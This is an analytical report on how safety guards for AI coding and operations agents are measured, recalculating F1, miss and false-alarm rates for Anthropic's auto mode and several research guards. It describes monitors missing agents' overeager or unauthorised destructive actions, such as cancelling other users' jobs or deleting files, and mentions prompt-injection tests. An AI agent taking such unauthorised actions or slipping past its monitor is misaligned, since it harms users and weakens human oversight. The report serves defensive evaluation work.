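Anthropic published no F1 scores, so the ones below were calculated from the error rates it published, as if the harmful actions and the benign calls had come from one stream of work.

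| Source of the harmful cases | Harm rate | F1, fast filter alone | F1, filter and reasoning check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions | 50% | 0.925 | 0.905 |
| Real overeager actions | 1% | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Synthetic actions | 50% | 0.950 | 0.969 |
| Synthetic actions | 1% | 0.19 | 0.81 |

On a balanced set with the real overeager actions, the fast filter has a higher F1 than the full pipeline, but it blocks one benign call in twelve. A researcher who chose between them by F1 on that set would ship the fast filter. At a harm rate of 1 percent, the full pipeline's F1 is four times the fast filter's.

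When half of 10,000 actions are harmful, the reasoning check removes 405 false alarms and adds 520 misses. When only 100 are harmful, it removes about 800 false alarms and adds about ten misses. F1 is the same with or without the check at a harm rate of about 39 percent, and higher with the check at any rate below that.

The evidence that the pipeline beats the fast filter at low harm rates is much stronger than the evidence that the filter beats the pipeline at high ones. On the balanced set, the filter leads with an F1 of 0.925, but the pipeline's F1 could be anywhere from 0.82 to 0.95 if its true miss rate is between 9 and 30 percent. With the synthetic actions, the pipeline wins on a balanced set too, because the reasoning check misses fewer of them. At a harm rate of 1 percent, the same range of miss rates gives the pipeline an F1 between 0.67 and 0.79, far above the filter's 0.18.

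The reasoning check may not have been the best way to cut false alarms. The filter's answer is a single token with a probability, so Anthropic could also have raised the filter's threshold until it flagged 0.4 percent of benign calls, then measured its recall. Chegini and colleagues found that models without reasoning often did better at such strict false-positive limits. The post gives only one operating point for each version, so it doesn't show whether reasoning helped more than a stricter threshold would have.

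A developer might still prefer the fast filter in some settings. If each false alarm causes one retry and a miss could wipe a production database, 80 retries are worth accepting to prevent one disaster. The same 80 false alarms are much harder to justify if each has to wait for a person. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems instead of leaving them to auto mode.

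### A dangerous command among routine prompts

The August 2026 post compares auto mode with human approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with auto mode's verdicts on the same commands.

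| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, and the testers blocked 13.6 percent. The testers' block rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed the same. The testers' decline resembles the one in Axelsson's argument about intrusion alarms, where operators stopped trusting an alarm that was usually false.

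The difference is too large to be chance, but it is only a difference in recall. Every planted command was dangerous, so the experiment can't produce a false-positive rate, and a guard that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which makes them easier to judge than overeager actions based on too broad a reading of a vague request. Still, the 11 percent miss rate falls within the interval of 9 to 30 percent for the 52 real cases, so it is compatible with them.

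The testers used a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, so they may have been less careful than programmers protecting their own work. But real users approve 97 percent of prompts, so they don't seem very suspicious either.

A fair comparison would also need false-positive rates for both users and auto mode. Users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, so if nearly all prompts are for harmless commands, they wrongly reject at most about 3 percent of harmless ones. Auto mode's only published rate on real traffic is the earlier 0.4 percent. These numbers suggest that auto mode didn't reach 89 percent by blocking indiscriminately, but they come from different commands and possibly from different versions of the guard.

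The rest of the post has the same gap. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote synthetic attacks against the guard, which missed 12 percent of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 percent afterward. Anthropic warns that the 7 percent figure doesn't apply to real traffic. It doesn't report false-positive rates from before and after the change, so part of the gain could come from blocking more actions overall, including harmless ones. But the main change was to give the guard more information about the project, such as whether a code repository is public, and that could well reduce both misses and false positives.

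In sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In a commissioned test of planted instructions, no attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models with auto mode on, but only 0.09 percent succeeded with it off, so the guard had few successful attacks to prevent.

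The post reports that among business customers, auto mode users ship about 25 percent more code changes, though early adopters may differ from other users. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, sees a blocked action in about 10 percent of sessions, which Anthropic takes as evidence that the guard is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. The figure doesn't separate correct blocks from false ones. At a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, false alarms alone would cause a block in about 10 percent of sessions with 26 checked calls each (calculated for this report).

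### The stress test on 253 actions

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the first independent evaluation of auto mode and got very different numbers. They wrote 128 requests for routine operations work, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", and varied how specific the request was, how many targets it could match, and whether it concerned a test or production system. A fixed rule determined which targets the user had authorised for each request, so cancelling the user's own job for that ticket counted as safe, while cancelling someone else's similarly named job counted as unsafe.

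In these sessions, the agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, 142 of them unsafe. Auto mode allowed 115 of the unsafe actions, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). It blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones, a false-positive rate of 19.8%. These counts give an F1 of 0.28, while flagging every action would give 0.72.

Recall is 19.0 percent, so across the whole test auto mode blocked safe and unsafe actions at about the same rate. The breakdown by task is more informative than these overall rates, which make the verdicts look random. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

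| Task | Unsafe actions | Recall | Safe actions | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 32 | 47% | 57 | 11% |
| Deleting branches | 22 | 23% | 10 | 20% |
| Deleting stored files | 84 | 7% | 4 | 25% |
| Restarting services | 4 | 25% | 40 | 33% |
| All tasks | 142 | 19% | 111 | 20% |

For cancelling jobs, the guard clearly did tell safe from unsafe. But more than half of the unsafe actions in the test come from deleting stored files, where it caught almost nothing, and more than a third of the safe ones come from restarting services, where it blocked the most. The totals mainly compare one task's unsafe actions with another task's safe ones. Retries add to this, because the agent tried blocked restarts again one at a time and each attempt counted as a new action. (The paper prints 29.5 percent as the false-positive rate for restarts, which is 13 blocks divided by all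 44 actions. Divided by the 40 safe ones, it is 32.5 percent.)

The classifier did not screen 93 of the 253 actions, because auto mode allows some kinds of action without a check. Ji and colleagues count the 51 unsafe ones among these as misses, which is reasonable from the point of view of a user harmed by them. On the 160 actions the classifier did screen, it missed 70.3 percent of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the safe ones. These figures are a better measure of the classifier itself, and they are still far higher than Anthropic's 17 and 0.4 percent.

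Most of the remaining difference comes from the cases, and Ji and colleagues say that their rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's. Anthropic's 52 harmful actions are accidents from real work, and its 10,000 benign calls are whatever employees' agents were doing. The stress test deliberately puts authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, so nearly every safe action resembles an unsafe one. It also leaves out read-only actions, which are easy to classify correctly. Many of its actions can't be classified correctly without information about who owns a job or which service a name refers to, and auto mode's classifier at that time received no tool outputs that could have provided it.

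In the stress test, the false-positive rate also depended heavily on the type of benign case. Auto mode blocked 9.2 percent of safe actions on test systems and 34.8 percent on production systems, although users had authorised the production actions just as clearly. Its miss rate fell from 88.1 percent on test systems to 74.7 percent on production systems. A team that mostly works on production systems could therefore have a false-positive rate far above the 0.4 percent figure.

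Despite these error rates, auto mode slightly raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely, from 29.7 percent to 32.8 percent. Most of the gain came from restarting services, the task with the highest false-positive rate. Ji and colleagues tested one agent model in April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, so both error rates may have changed.

Wu and colleagues ran auto mode on their own benchmark later in the year. It blocked 3.9 percent of the safe twins, and 62.7 percent of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. They kept auto mode's rules and two stages but used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the classifier, so these are not the error rates of the guard Anthropic ships.

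## What counts as one case and who decides that it was harmful

If a guard wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about a third of harmless sessions in which it checks 100 actions. Both figures are false-positive rates for the same guard, one per action and one per session. F1 also changes according to whether an action or a session counts as one case. It is affected by the labels too, and people can disagree about whether an action was harmful, especially when the answer depends on what the user had permission to do.

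### Steps, trajectories and sessions

Researchers can count each step, trajectory, or session as one case. A session may include several tasks from the same user. Many guards judge steps, so counting trajectories requires a rule for combining the step verdicts. *DreamGuard* counts a trajectory as flagged if the guard intervened at any step. A safe trajectory therefore becomes a false positive after one false alarm, even if the guard's other 40 verdicts were correct. An unsafe trajectory counts as a true positive no matter which step was flagged.

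In an invented example, an agent completes 100 runs of 20 steps each, and ten of the runs contain one harmful step each. The guard flags nine of the ten harmful steps and 20 of the 1,990 benign ones. All 20 false alarms fall in harmless runs.

| Unit | Harm rate | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.46 |
| Run, with the false alarms in 20 different runs | 10% | 22% | 0.46 |
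| Run, with the false alarms in four runs | 10% | 4.4% | 0.78 |

In the first two rows, the guard has nine true positives, one miss and 20 false positives. F1 is therefore the same in both, although the second row has only 90 benign cases instead of 1,990 and its false-positive rate is more than 20 times as high. In the last row, the false alarms are concentrated in fewer runs, so fewer runs count as false positives and F1 is higher.

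Counting by run can also hide a miss. If one of the 20 false alarms had come in the run whose harmful step the guard missed, the any-step rule would count all ten harmful runs as caught.

### How false alarms accumulate

A guard with a false-positive rate of f per action lets one harmless action through with probability 1 − f. If its errors are independent, it lets n of them through in a row with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore:

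1 − (1 − f)^n

For auto mode's published rate of 0.4 percent and 100 checked actions, this is 1 − 0.996^100, or 0.33.

| False-positive rate per action | 10 actions | 100 actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.4% | 4% | 33% | 98% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |

The formula also works in reverse, which helps when two papers use different units. The language-model judge in StepShield flagged 5.6 percent of clean runs, which looks 14 times worse than auto mode's 0.4 percent. But runs in that benchmark average 12.7 steps. If the clean test runs were about that long and the errors were independent, the judge's rate per step was about 0.45 percent. (The two guards judged very different actions, so this doesn't show that they are equally good.)

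A guard's errors at different steps of the same run are probably not independent. Felicia and colleagues point out that the rules in their pattern-matching guard respond to syntax that appears throughout a run, so a run with one false match will often have several. A guard that reads the run's history processes mostly the same text at every step, and a vague request that caused an error at step five is still there at step six. *DreamGuard* links the steps directly by including a running average of earlier risk scores in each new score. When an agent retries an action that was wrongly blocked, the guard may also make the same mistake again.

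At a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, a session of 100 harmless actions produces 0.4 false alarms on average, whether or not the errors are independent. If the alarms came in bursts of four, only about one session in ten would have any. But those sessions would be disrupted more, because auto mode stops the agent and asks the user after three blocks in a row.

A developer can avoid assuming that errors at different steps are independent by setting the threshold on whole runs. *DreamGuard* takes a sample of safe runs and records the highest risk score in each. With 99 safe runs and a target of 5 percent, the threshold is the 95th-lowest of those scores. A new safe run from the same source then has about a 5 percent chance of reaching the threshold at any step, however its errors cluster.

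It matters a lot whether new runs come from the same source as the calibration runs. DreamGuard's false-positive rate was 3.7 percent on new runs from the benchmark that supplied the calibration runs. With the same thresholds, it was 9.8, 13.6 and 29.4 percent on three other benchmarks. The 3.7 percent figure is uncertain because the published percentages suggest that it was one flagged run out of 27, which would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.7 to 18 percent (a calculated 95 percent Wilson interval).

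### When the alarm comes

A guard that blocks actions has to raise its alarm before the damage is done. StepShield marks the first rogue step in each rogue run, which allows Felicia and colleagues to measure timing. Their evaluation shows the guard one step at a time and records only its first alarm. They then calculate an early intervention rate:

early intervention rate = rogue runs first flagged at the first rogue step or up to three steps later / all rogue runs flagged

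An alarm before the first rogue step does not count as a catch, because nothing had gone wrong yet. The last column below, calculated from the published rates, counts a rogue run as caught only if the first alarm fell within the window.

| Guard | Recall | F1 | Early intervention rate | F1 with timely alarms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 95.4% | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Pattern guard, then judge | 75.9% | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
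| Pattern guard | 86.1% | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

The pattern guard flagged 93 of the 108 rogue runs, and all 93 count as true positives in its F1 score. Only about 21 of those alarms came within the window. A guard that flagged every run at a random step would have an early intervention rate of 0.24, so the pattern guard's timing is no better than chance. On average, its first alarm came five steps before the violation.

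According to the paper's abstract, over three-quarters of the pattern guard's alarms came before any violation, but the results section reports only that the majority did. The early intervention rate shows that 77 percent of the alarms fell outside the window, and some of those could have been late.

The combined guard in the middle row runs the pattern rules first and calls the judge only when the rules give an uncertain result, so the judge does not check steps that the rules misclassify with high confidence.

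An alarm five steps before the violation still prevents the harm if the system aborts the run. But the pattern guard also raised an alarm on 78 percent of clean runs, so aborting at every alarm would end most of those too. If the system instead lets the agent continue after an alarm, the guard has to raise another when the violation happens. The evaluation stops at the first alarm, so it doesn't show whether the guard would.

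The early intervention rate leaves out missed runs, so a guard that caught one rogue run on time and missed the other 107 would score 1.0. Multiplying the rate by recall gives the share of all rogue runs caught early, which is about 85 percent for the judge and 19 percent for the pattern guard. The three-step window is also lenient for irreversible actions, since an alarm one step after an agent has wiped a database counts as early.

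*DreamGuard* measures timing in nearly the opposite way. Its metric is the share of unsafe runs in which the guard intervenes before the first hazardous step. An alarm five steps earlier counts as a success, but an alarm at the hazardous step itself does not, even though it would still block the action. The metric is meant to reward foresight. In the paper's example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder, and later creates a public link to it. Only the last action exposes the file, but a good guard might predict it from the earlier ones.

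A guard can score well on this metric by flagging everything. On one benchmark, the full DreamGuard system intervened before the hazard in 34.8 percent of unsafe runs and flagged 9.8 percent of safe ones. A version without its first training stage did so in 63.0 percent of unsafe runs but flagged 92.0 percent of safe ones.

Both measures also require people to agree on the step at which a run became harmful. When two annotators marked that step on three of DreamGuard's benchmarks, they chose exactly the same step in 80 to 88 percent of cases. A one-step difference can change whether an alarm counts as early or late.

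### The same action with and without permission

Whether an agent's action is harmful often depends on facts outside the action, as in the example of the deleted branches. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this with 50 scenarios, each with one fixed operation, such as a refund of a certain amount to a certain customer. Each scenario has four versions that differ only in the evidence of permission. The refund might be lawful while a manager's delegation is active and forbidden after it is withdrawn. Two versions are lawful and two are forbidden, so a guard that has learned only that refunds are risky gets half of them wrong.

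Three annotators with security experience independently labelled the 200 versions and all agreed on 186. They discussed the other 14 and changed three of the initial majority labels. Two labels remain debatable because those cases are undecided under a stricter reading of who may issue an approval.

Jing and colleagues tested eight guard configurations on 160 of the versions, half of them forbidden. Two configurations, one using the general model Qwen3.5-27B and the other OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, made no errors. The chat moderator Qwen3Guard let through all 80 lawful requests and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones, which gives it a precision of 100 percent and an F1 of 0.18 (calculated).

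The two models with perfect scores both made mistakes on a second test, which uses 1,215 requests from public examples for two access-control systems. The systems' own software determines the correct answers, so they don't depend on annotators' judgment. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one request and wrongly denied ten. Safeguard wrongly denied 174 of the 767 permitted requests, or 23 percent. One of these was a user's request for access to an expense claim she had submitted.

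Adding a second reviewer can cause a guard to block more lawful requests. When Jing and colleagues required both models to approve a request, this eliminated the last wrong approval but raised the number of lawful requests blocked from 10 to 181. The calculated F1 for forbidden requests fell from 0.99 to 0.83.

They also found that a system can block a request without the model having judged it forbidden. In one setup, they asked the smaller Qwen3.5-9B to list the policy's requirements and its evidence along with its decision. The system blocked all 80 forbidden requests, an apparently perfect recall, but the model had correctly denied only 22 of them. The system blocked the other 58 because it couldn't get a usable decision from the model's answer. Only ten of the 80 lawful requests went through.

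Jing and colleagues then forced the model to answer in a fixed format. In that run, the guard let through 71 lawful requests and still no forbidden ones, although repeated runs let through up to six forbidden requests. If every block counts as a flag, F1 rises from 0.70 to 0.95 (calculated). A paper that reports only whether the system stopped the action will credit the guard for blocks caused by its own formatting failures. Papers should therefore report how they count unusable answers.

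### How label errors limit F1

Some actions are hard to label even with all the evidence. Annotators who judged the partial runs in *PreAct-Bench* had an average agreement of about 0.46, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Mou and colleagues give doubtful cases a middle label, "controversial". Someone must still decide whether to count those cases as harmful or harmless, and that choice can change the results a great deal.

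One of their test sets has 731 steps, with 206 labelled safe, 315 controversial and 210 unsafe. The strict scoring they emphasise counts controversial steps as unsafe, which makes the harm rate 72 percent and gives a guard that flags every step an F1 of 0.84. Counting controversial steps as safe lowers the harm rate to 29 percent and that guard's F1 to 0.45 (all four figures are calculated from the step counts). GPT-4o's strict F1 on this set is 0.85, barely higher than that of a guard that flags every step.

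Labeling mistakes also limit the F1 score of even a perfect guard. Suppose annotators mislabel 5 percent of harmful cases as benign and 5 percent of benign cases as harmful. The guard's correct answers on those cases are then scored as errors. The figures below are for 10,000 cases.

| True harm rate | Truly harmful | Labelled harmful | Both | Measured F1 of a perfect guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
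| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,750 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,400 | 950 | 0.79 |
| 1% | 100 | 590 | 95 | 0.28 |

The general formula, for an error rate of e in both classes, is:

measured F1 = 2π(1 − e) / (π + π(1 − e) + (1 − π)e)

On a balanced set, the F1 ceiling is 1 − e, where e is the label error rate. When harm is rare enough, most of the cases labelled harmful are mislabelled benign ones, and a perfect guard is scored as missing them. A test set with a realistic harm rate therefore needs much cleaner labels than a balanced one.

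A labeling error rate of 5 percent on benign cases is probably too high for routine actions such as reading a file, and errors should concentrate in doubtful cases. Careful annotation can also get well below 5 percent. Jing and colleagues' annotators changed three of the 200 labels (1.5 percent) after discussion. A guard that agreed with every final label would have had an F1 of about 0.985 against the initial labels (calculated).

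A guard that makes the same mistakes as the annotators can score above the ceiling. If one language model labels both the training data and the test set, a guard can learn that model's errors and score higher than a guard that is always right. *DreamGuard* reduces this risk by having two people review the step labels that a language model proposed for three of its benchmarks.

### Recorded runs and live agents

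Most F1 scores for guards come from recorded runs, in which the agent's next step is the same whatever the guard decides. In live use, a blocked agent may find a safe route, try the same action in another form, or give up on the user's task.

Mou and colleagues tested their guard live as well as on recordings. When the system sent the guard's analysis back to the agent, harmful tool calls fell by 65 percent on average, and the agents completed about 10 percent more of their benign tasks under prompt injection. The table shows the AgentDojo results with GPT-4o as the agent.

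| Response to an alarm | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| Abort the run | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| Send feedback to the agent | 1.2% | 42.8% |

The last two rows use the same guard model, so their F1 on recorded steps is the same. Aborting reduced the number of completed tasks by a fifth, while feedback raised it by more than half. The aborting system also had a separate filter for incoming text, which may explain part of the difference. The gain from feedback depends on the agent. With the smaller Qwen2.5-14B, feedback left task completion almost unchanged, at 42.7 percent compared with 42.6 percent without a guard.

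The content of the guard's feedback also affects how often attacks succeed. In another prompt-injection test with Qwen2.5-14B, attacks succeeded 7 percent of the time when the agent received the guard's full analysis and 26 percent when it received only the safety rating.

*DreamGuard* lets readers directly compare recorded and live results for several guards. The researchers ran the guards on recorded trajectories from a security benchmark, then attached each one to a live GPT-5.1 agent for 100 cases from the same benchmark, 48 of them unsafe.

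| Guard | F1 on recorded runs | Live safety rate on unsafe cases | Live utility rate on benign cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamGuard | 0.829 | 72.9% | 90.4% |
| PolicyGuard | 0.791 | 50.0% | 80.8% |
| TRACES | 0.707 | 56.3% | 90.4% |
| GuardAgent | 0.538 | 50.0% | 76.9% |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 0.536 | 31.3% | 90.4% |
| SafePred | 0.205 | 41.7% | 67.3% |
| No guard | n/a | 18.8% | 94.2% |

F1 on the recorded tests is a rough guide to live safety. A higher F1 mostly goes with a higher safety rate, but PolicyGuard leads GuardAgent by 25 points on F1 and both have a live safety rate of 50 percent. SafePred has by far the lowest F1 but a higher safety rate than AgentDoG-1.5, though it prevents a lot of benign work. With only 48 unsafe cases, a rate of 50 percent has a calculated 95 percent interval of 36 to 64 percent, so some of the mismatch between F1 and safety rate may be due to chance.

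Zhao, Liu and colleagues studied guards that predict the consequences of an action before the agent takes it (*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, 2026). They compared agents with no predictions, agents that could consult predictions as advice, and agents whose actions had to pass a gate based on the predictions. They tested four models as agents in two environments, one with digital office work and one with simulated household tasks.

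In the digital environment, the gate improved adherence to safety rules for all four models, by 3 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. Advice alone helped two models slightly and made the other two worse. In the household environment, the gate raised the share of tasks completed safely for only one model, Gemini-3.7-Flash, and lowered it for the other three. The title is fair, although the gate did better in the digital environment than a reader would expect from it. The findings cover only guards that work by prediction.

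On recorded runs, Zhao and colleagues found that models could predict risk with fairly high accuracy and still miss many of the risky steps, because most steps were safe. Their live tests suggest that accurate predictions may not be what made the agents safer. When they replaced the predictions for Qwen3.5-27B with irrelevant text, safety adherence rose by another 3.5 points, while task completion fell by 10.5. When they inverted the predictions, adherence reached 90.1, higher than with the real ones, but task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule, so live safety scores should be reported with task completion, for the same reason that recall should be reported with a false-positive rate.

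More accurate information didn't help much either. Zhao and colleagues also ran each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment and gave the agent feedback based on the result. Safety adherence was 84.7, compared with 85.1 when the feedback was based on ordinary predictions, and task completion was 78.3, compared with 82.4.

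## What a state-of-the-art claim has to show

A paper's claim that a guard is "state of the art" can mean that the guard has the highest F1 on one named test set, that its F1 is above a fixed bar such as 0.90, or that it is the best guard to put around a working agent. A table of F1 scores can show which guard scored highest on a test set, but it is much weaker evidence that a guard has passed a meaningful bar, and it leaves out most of what a developer needs to know to choose a guard.

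### The case for ranking guards by F1

Researchers have good reasons to rank guards by F1. One number per guard makes a long table easy to read, and a guard that hardly flags anything gets a low score. In *AgentDoG*, the chat moderator ShieldGemma-27B flagged three harmful runs in R-Judge and no others, and its F1 was 2 out of 100.

F1 also ranks guards fairly if they judge the same cases against the same labels, under the same decision rule. A guard that misses fewer harmful cases than another and raises no more false alarms always gets the higher F1. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages for R-Judge, which are consistent with 564 runs.

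| Guard | F1 | Missed, of 298 harmful runs | False alarms, of 266 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.3 | 23 | 4 |
| AgentDoG-4B | 92.7 | 6 | 40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.8 | 9 | 43 |

AgentDoG-4B, the paper's 4-billion-parameter guard, missed fewer harmful runs and raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5.2, so on these runs it was the better guard however the two errors are weighted. Gemini 3 Flash raised a tenth as many false alarms as AgentDoG but missed almost four times as many harmful runs. Gemini ranks first on F1 because F1 counts a miss and a false alarm equally. A developer who cares mainly about misses would choose AgentDoG.

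### An F1 above a fixed bar

The difficulty of reaching an F1 score of 0.90, or 90 on the 100-point scale that many papers use, depends on the test set, so a fixed bar is not necessarily stricter than a ranking. If more than 82 percent of the cases are harmful, a guard that flags everything scores above 90 (calculated), as it would on two of the four sets of BraveGuard runs.

Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA*, a news article about four open guards from the Chinese company Ant Group, reports that all four score above 94 percent on three multilingual test sets. Ant Group's paper, *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), claims scores that high on only two of the sets. On the third, the guards score between 88.2 and 91.3.

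These guards screen one user prompt or one agent response at a time for threats such as prompt injection, data theft and destructive commands. Ant Group's security lab built both the guards and all three test sets. The two sets with scores above 94, one of prompts and one of responses, came from the same four-stage process as the training data. In that process, language models write pairs of harmful and harmless examples for each of 185 kinds of risk. As precautions, the lab used different instructions for the test examples, deleted any that nearly duplicated a training example, and kept only those on which at least four of seven language models agreed. But two of the seven had also labelled the training data, so the guards had already learned from those models' labels.

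Part of SingGuard's lead on the lab's own tests probably comes from having learned the lab's definitions of risk. In another experiment, the lab used its training data to train small classifiers on top of Llama Guard 3, a chat moderator from 2024, without changing the moderator itself. This raised the moderator's F1 on the prompt set by 17.6 points, according to Help Net Security, and put it ahead of every outside guard on all three test sets.

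For the third set, the lab took 562 prompts from five public benchmarks, translated them into many languages and had the seven models label the results. All the figures below except the guard's F1 and recall are calculated.

| Test set | Harm rate | F1 for flagging everything | F1, 9B SingGuard | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 46% | 63 | 97.0 | 98.6% | 4% |
| Responses | 48% | 65 | 98.3 | 99.5% | 3% |
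| Prompts from public benchmarks | 67% | 81 | 91.3 | 97.6% | 33% |

The largest SingGuard model passes an F1 of 90 on all three sets, but on the third it flags a third of the harmless prompts. Its F1 stays high there because most of that set's prompts are harmful. With the same error rates on a balanced set, its F1 would be 84. Its ranking above other guards is better supported than its claim to pass 90, because the best guard outside the SingGuard family, a newer version of AgentDoG, has an F1 of 84.7 and flagged 73 percent of the harmless prompts (calculated).

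Some of SingGuard's false alarms may also come from doubtful labels. The lab started only with prompts in which it saw a risk, so many of the prompts labelled harmless probably got that label from a later vote by the models.

F1 is even less useful on a test set with no harmless cases. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a small neural network on ordinary agent plans to flag plans that don't suit the task or whose steps don't fit together. The network got F1 scores of 88 and 94 on two roughly balanced sets, for which GPT-5 had inserted wrong steps into good plans. For two outside sets, 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 184 logs of failed runs, Advani reported only recall (86 and 92 percent), because the sets contained only anomalies and because he considered missed anomalies riskier than false alarms.

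Dropping F1 was the right choice. When every run is an anomaly, every alarm is correct, so precision is 100 percent and those recalls would have given F1 scores of 92 and 96. Pooling all the test cases wouldn't have helped much, since 83 percent of them are anomalies and a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 90.6 (all figures calculated).

A guard can get perfect recall by flagging everything. A DeepSeek model used as a judge caught all 184 failures, compared with 92 percent for Trajectory Guard. But on the balanced sets it flagged about 23 percent of the good plans, while Trajectory Guard flagged about 5 percent (calculated from precision and recall). We don't know whether the 5 percent would hold for the outside runs. A guard that has learned what ordinary plans look like in two datasets may flag anything in an unfamiliar style, which would look like good recall on a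 set of anomalies. Advani says the results validate generalization to real failures, but showing that would require testing the guard on normal runs from the same sources.

### From the highest F1 to the best guard

To conclude that the guard with the highest F1 is the best one for use, a reader has to accept at least these premises:

- The guards judged the same cases against the same labels.
- The test set has the same harm rate as the traffic that the guard will check.
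- The guards' thresholds are comparable.
- The gap in F1 is larger than sampling error.
- The guards keep the same order on other test sets.

Each premise fails in at least one published comparison.

### Cases and labels

AgentDoG-4B has an F1 of 93.0 on ATBench in its own paper and 68.8 in a later comparison by Zheng and colleagues. The scores probably differ because the benchmark changed. In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a version with 1,000 runs instead of 500, on which the same guard scores 71.1. Several of them also worked on AgentDoG, so the 71.1 doesn't come from a rival team.

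| Guard | F1 on 500 runs | F1 on 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-4B | 93.0 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7 | 71.8 |
| ShieldAgent | 70.9 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.1 | 74.9 |
| Flagging everything (calculated) | 66.7 | 66.4 |

Gemini 3 Flash moves from last to first among these four models. AgentDoG still scores higher than every other dedicated guard on the new version, but by a smaller margin, and its score is now less than five points above what a guard would get by flagging everything.

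Most of AgentDoG's fall comes from false alarms. Its recall dropped from 95.6 to 88.9 percent, while its false-positive rate rose from 10 to 61 percent (calculated). The new runs are 2.6 times as long on average, and in some, a risk planted early takes effect only several turns later. The old version came from the same generation process as AgentDoG's training data, but with different tools, so the guard may also have learned cues that are less reliable in the new version. Neither paper separates these causes.

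Jiao and Anderson report even lower scores for AgentDoG on the 1,000-run version, but they use macro-F1. By that measure, AgentDoG scores 63.3 on their 200 test cases and 61.3 on all the runs. Li and colleagues' results convert to a macro-F1 of 61.7 (calculated), so the two papers agree.

Guards tested on the same cases may also be answering different questions. In the *SingGuard-NSFA* comparison, AgentDoG-4B has an F1 of 18.2 and a recall of 11 percent on the prompts from public benchmarks. AgentDoG is instructed to judge whether an agent took an unsafe action, and to count a run as safe if the agent refused a malicious request. A prompt that no agent has acted on contains no unsafe action, so "safe" is arguably the right answer to the question AgentDoG was trained on. The low score is a good reason not to use AgentDoG as a prompt filter, but it isn't evidence about how well AgentDoG judges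 runs.

Benchmarks also define harm differently. In one pair of runs from TraceSafe, an agent logs in to a user's Twitter account with a password the user has supplied. The tool's inputs are named "username" and "password" in the harmless version, but "u" and "p", with no descriptions, in the harmful one. The agent takes the same action in both, and nothing else differs. The harmful label is defensible, since an agent shouldn't put a password into an unlabelled field, but many developers wouldn't want a guard to stop the run. According to the counts in Jiao and Anderson, 630 of TraceSafe's 1,080 harmful runs involve some mismatch between an action and its tool's interface.

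### Harm rate and thresholds

The harm rate is the same for all guards on the same test, so their ranking is fair for that test, but it can change at a deployment's harm rate. The scores below are calculated from the R-Judge error counts, assuming each guard's recall and false-positive rate stay the same.

| Guard | F1 at a harm rate of 80% | At 53% (R-Judge) | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-4B | 97 | 93 | 12 |
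| Gemini 3 Flash | 96 | 95 | 54 |

AgentDoG would have the highest F1 on any set where more than about 68 percent of runs are harmful. If only 1 percent were harmful, Gemini 3 Flash would lead by a wide margin. Its F1 in that case is uncertain because its false-positive rate is estimated from only four false alarms, but even if that rate were 3.8 percent, the upper limit of its 95 percent Wilson interval, the F1 would be 32.

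The choice of threshold can change how guards rank, even on the same test cases. Jiao and Anderson first tested three guards with the decision rules their developers had released. They then used each benchmark's training data to choose a new threshold for each guard, and scored the guards again on the same test cases.

| Guard | TraceSafe, released rule | TraceSafe, new threshold | Mean of six benchmarks, released rule | Mean, new thresholds |
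|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 34.7 | 64.9 | 38.4 | 54.4 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 48.6 | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.9 |
| AgentDoG-4B | 44.7 | 52.3 | 62.3 | 65.5 |

On TraceSafe, Qwen3Guard moves from last place to first in macro-F1 with no change to the model. It seems to have ranked the runs better than its verdicts suggested but used the wrong threshold. AgentDoG still has the highest average across six benchmarks, but its lead over LlamaGuard3 shrinks from ten points to less than five.

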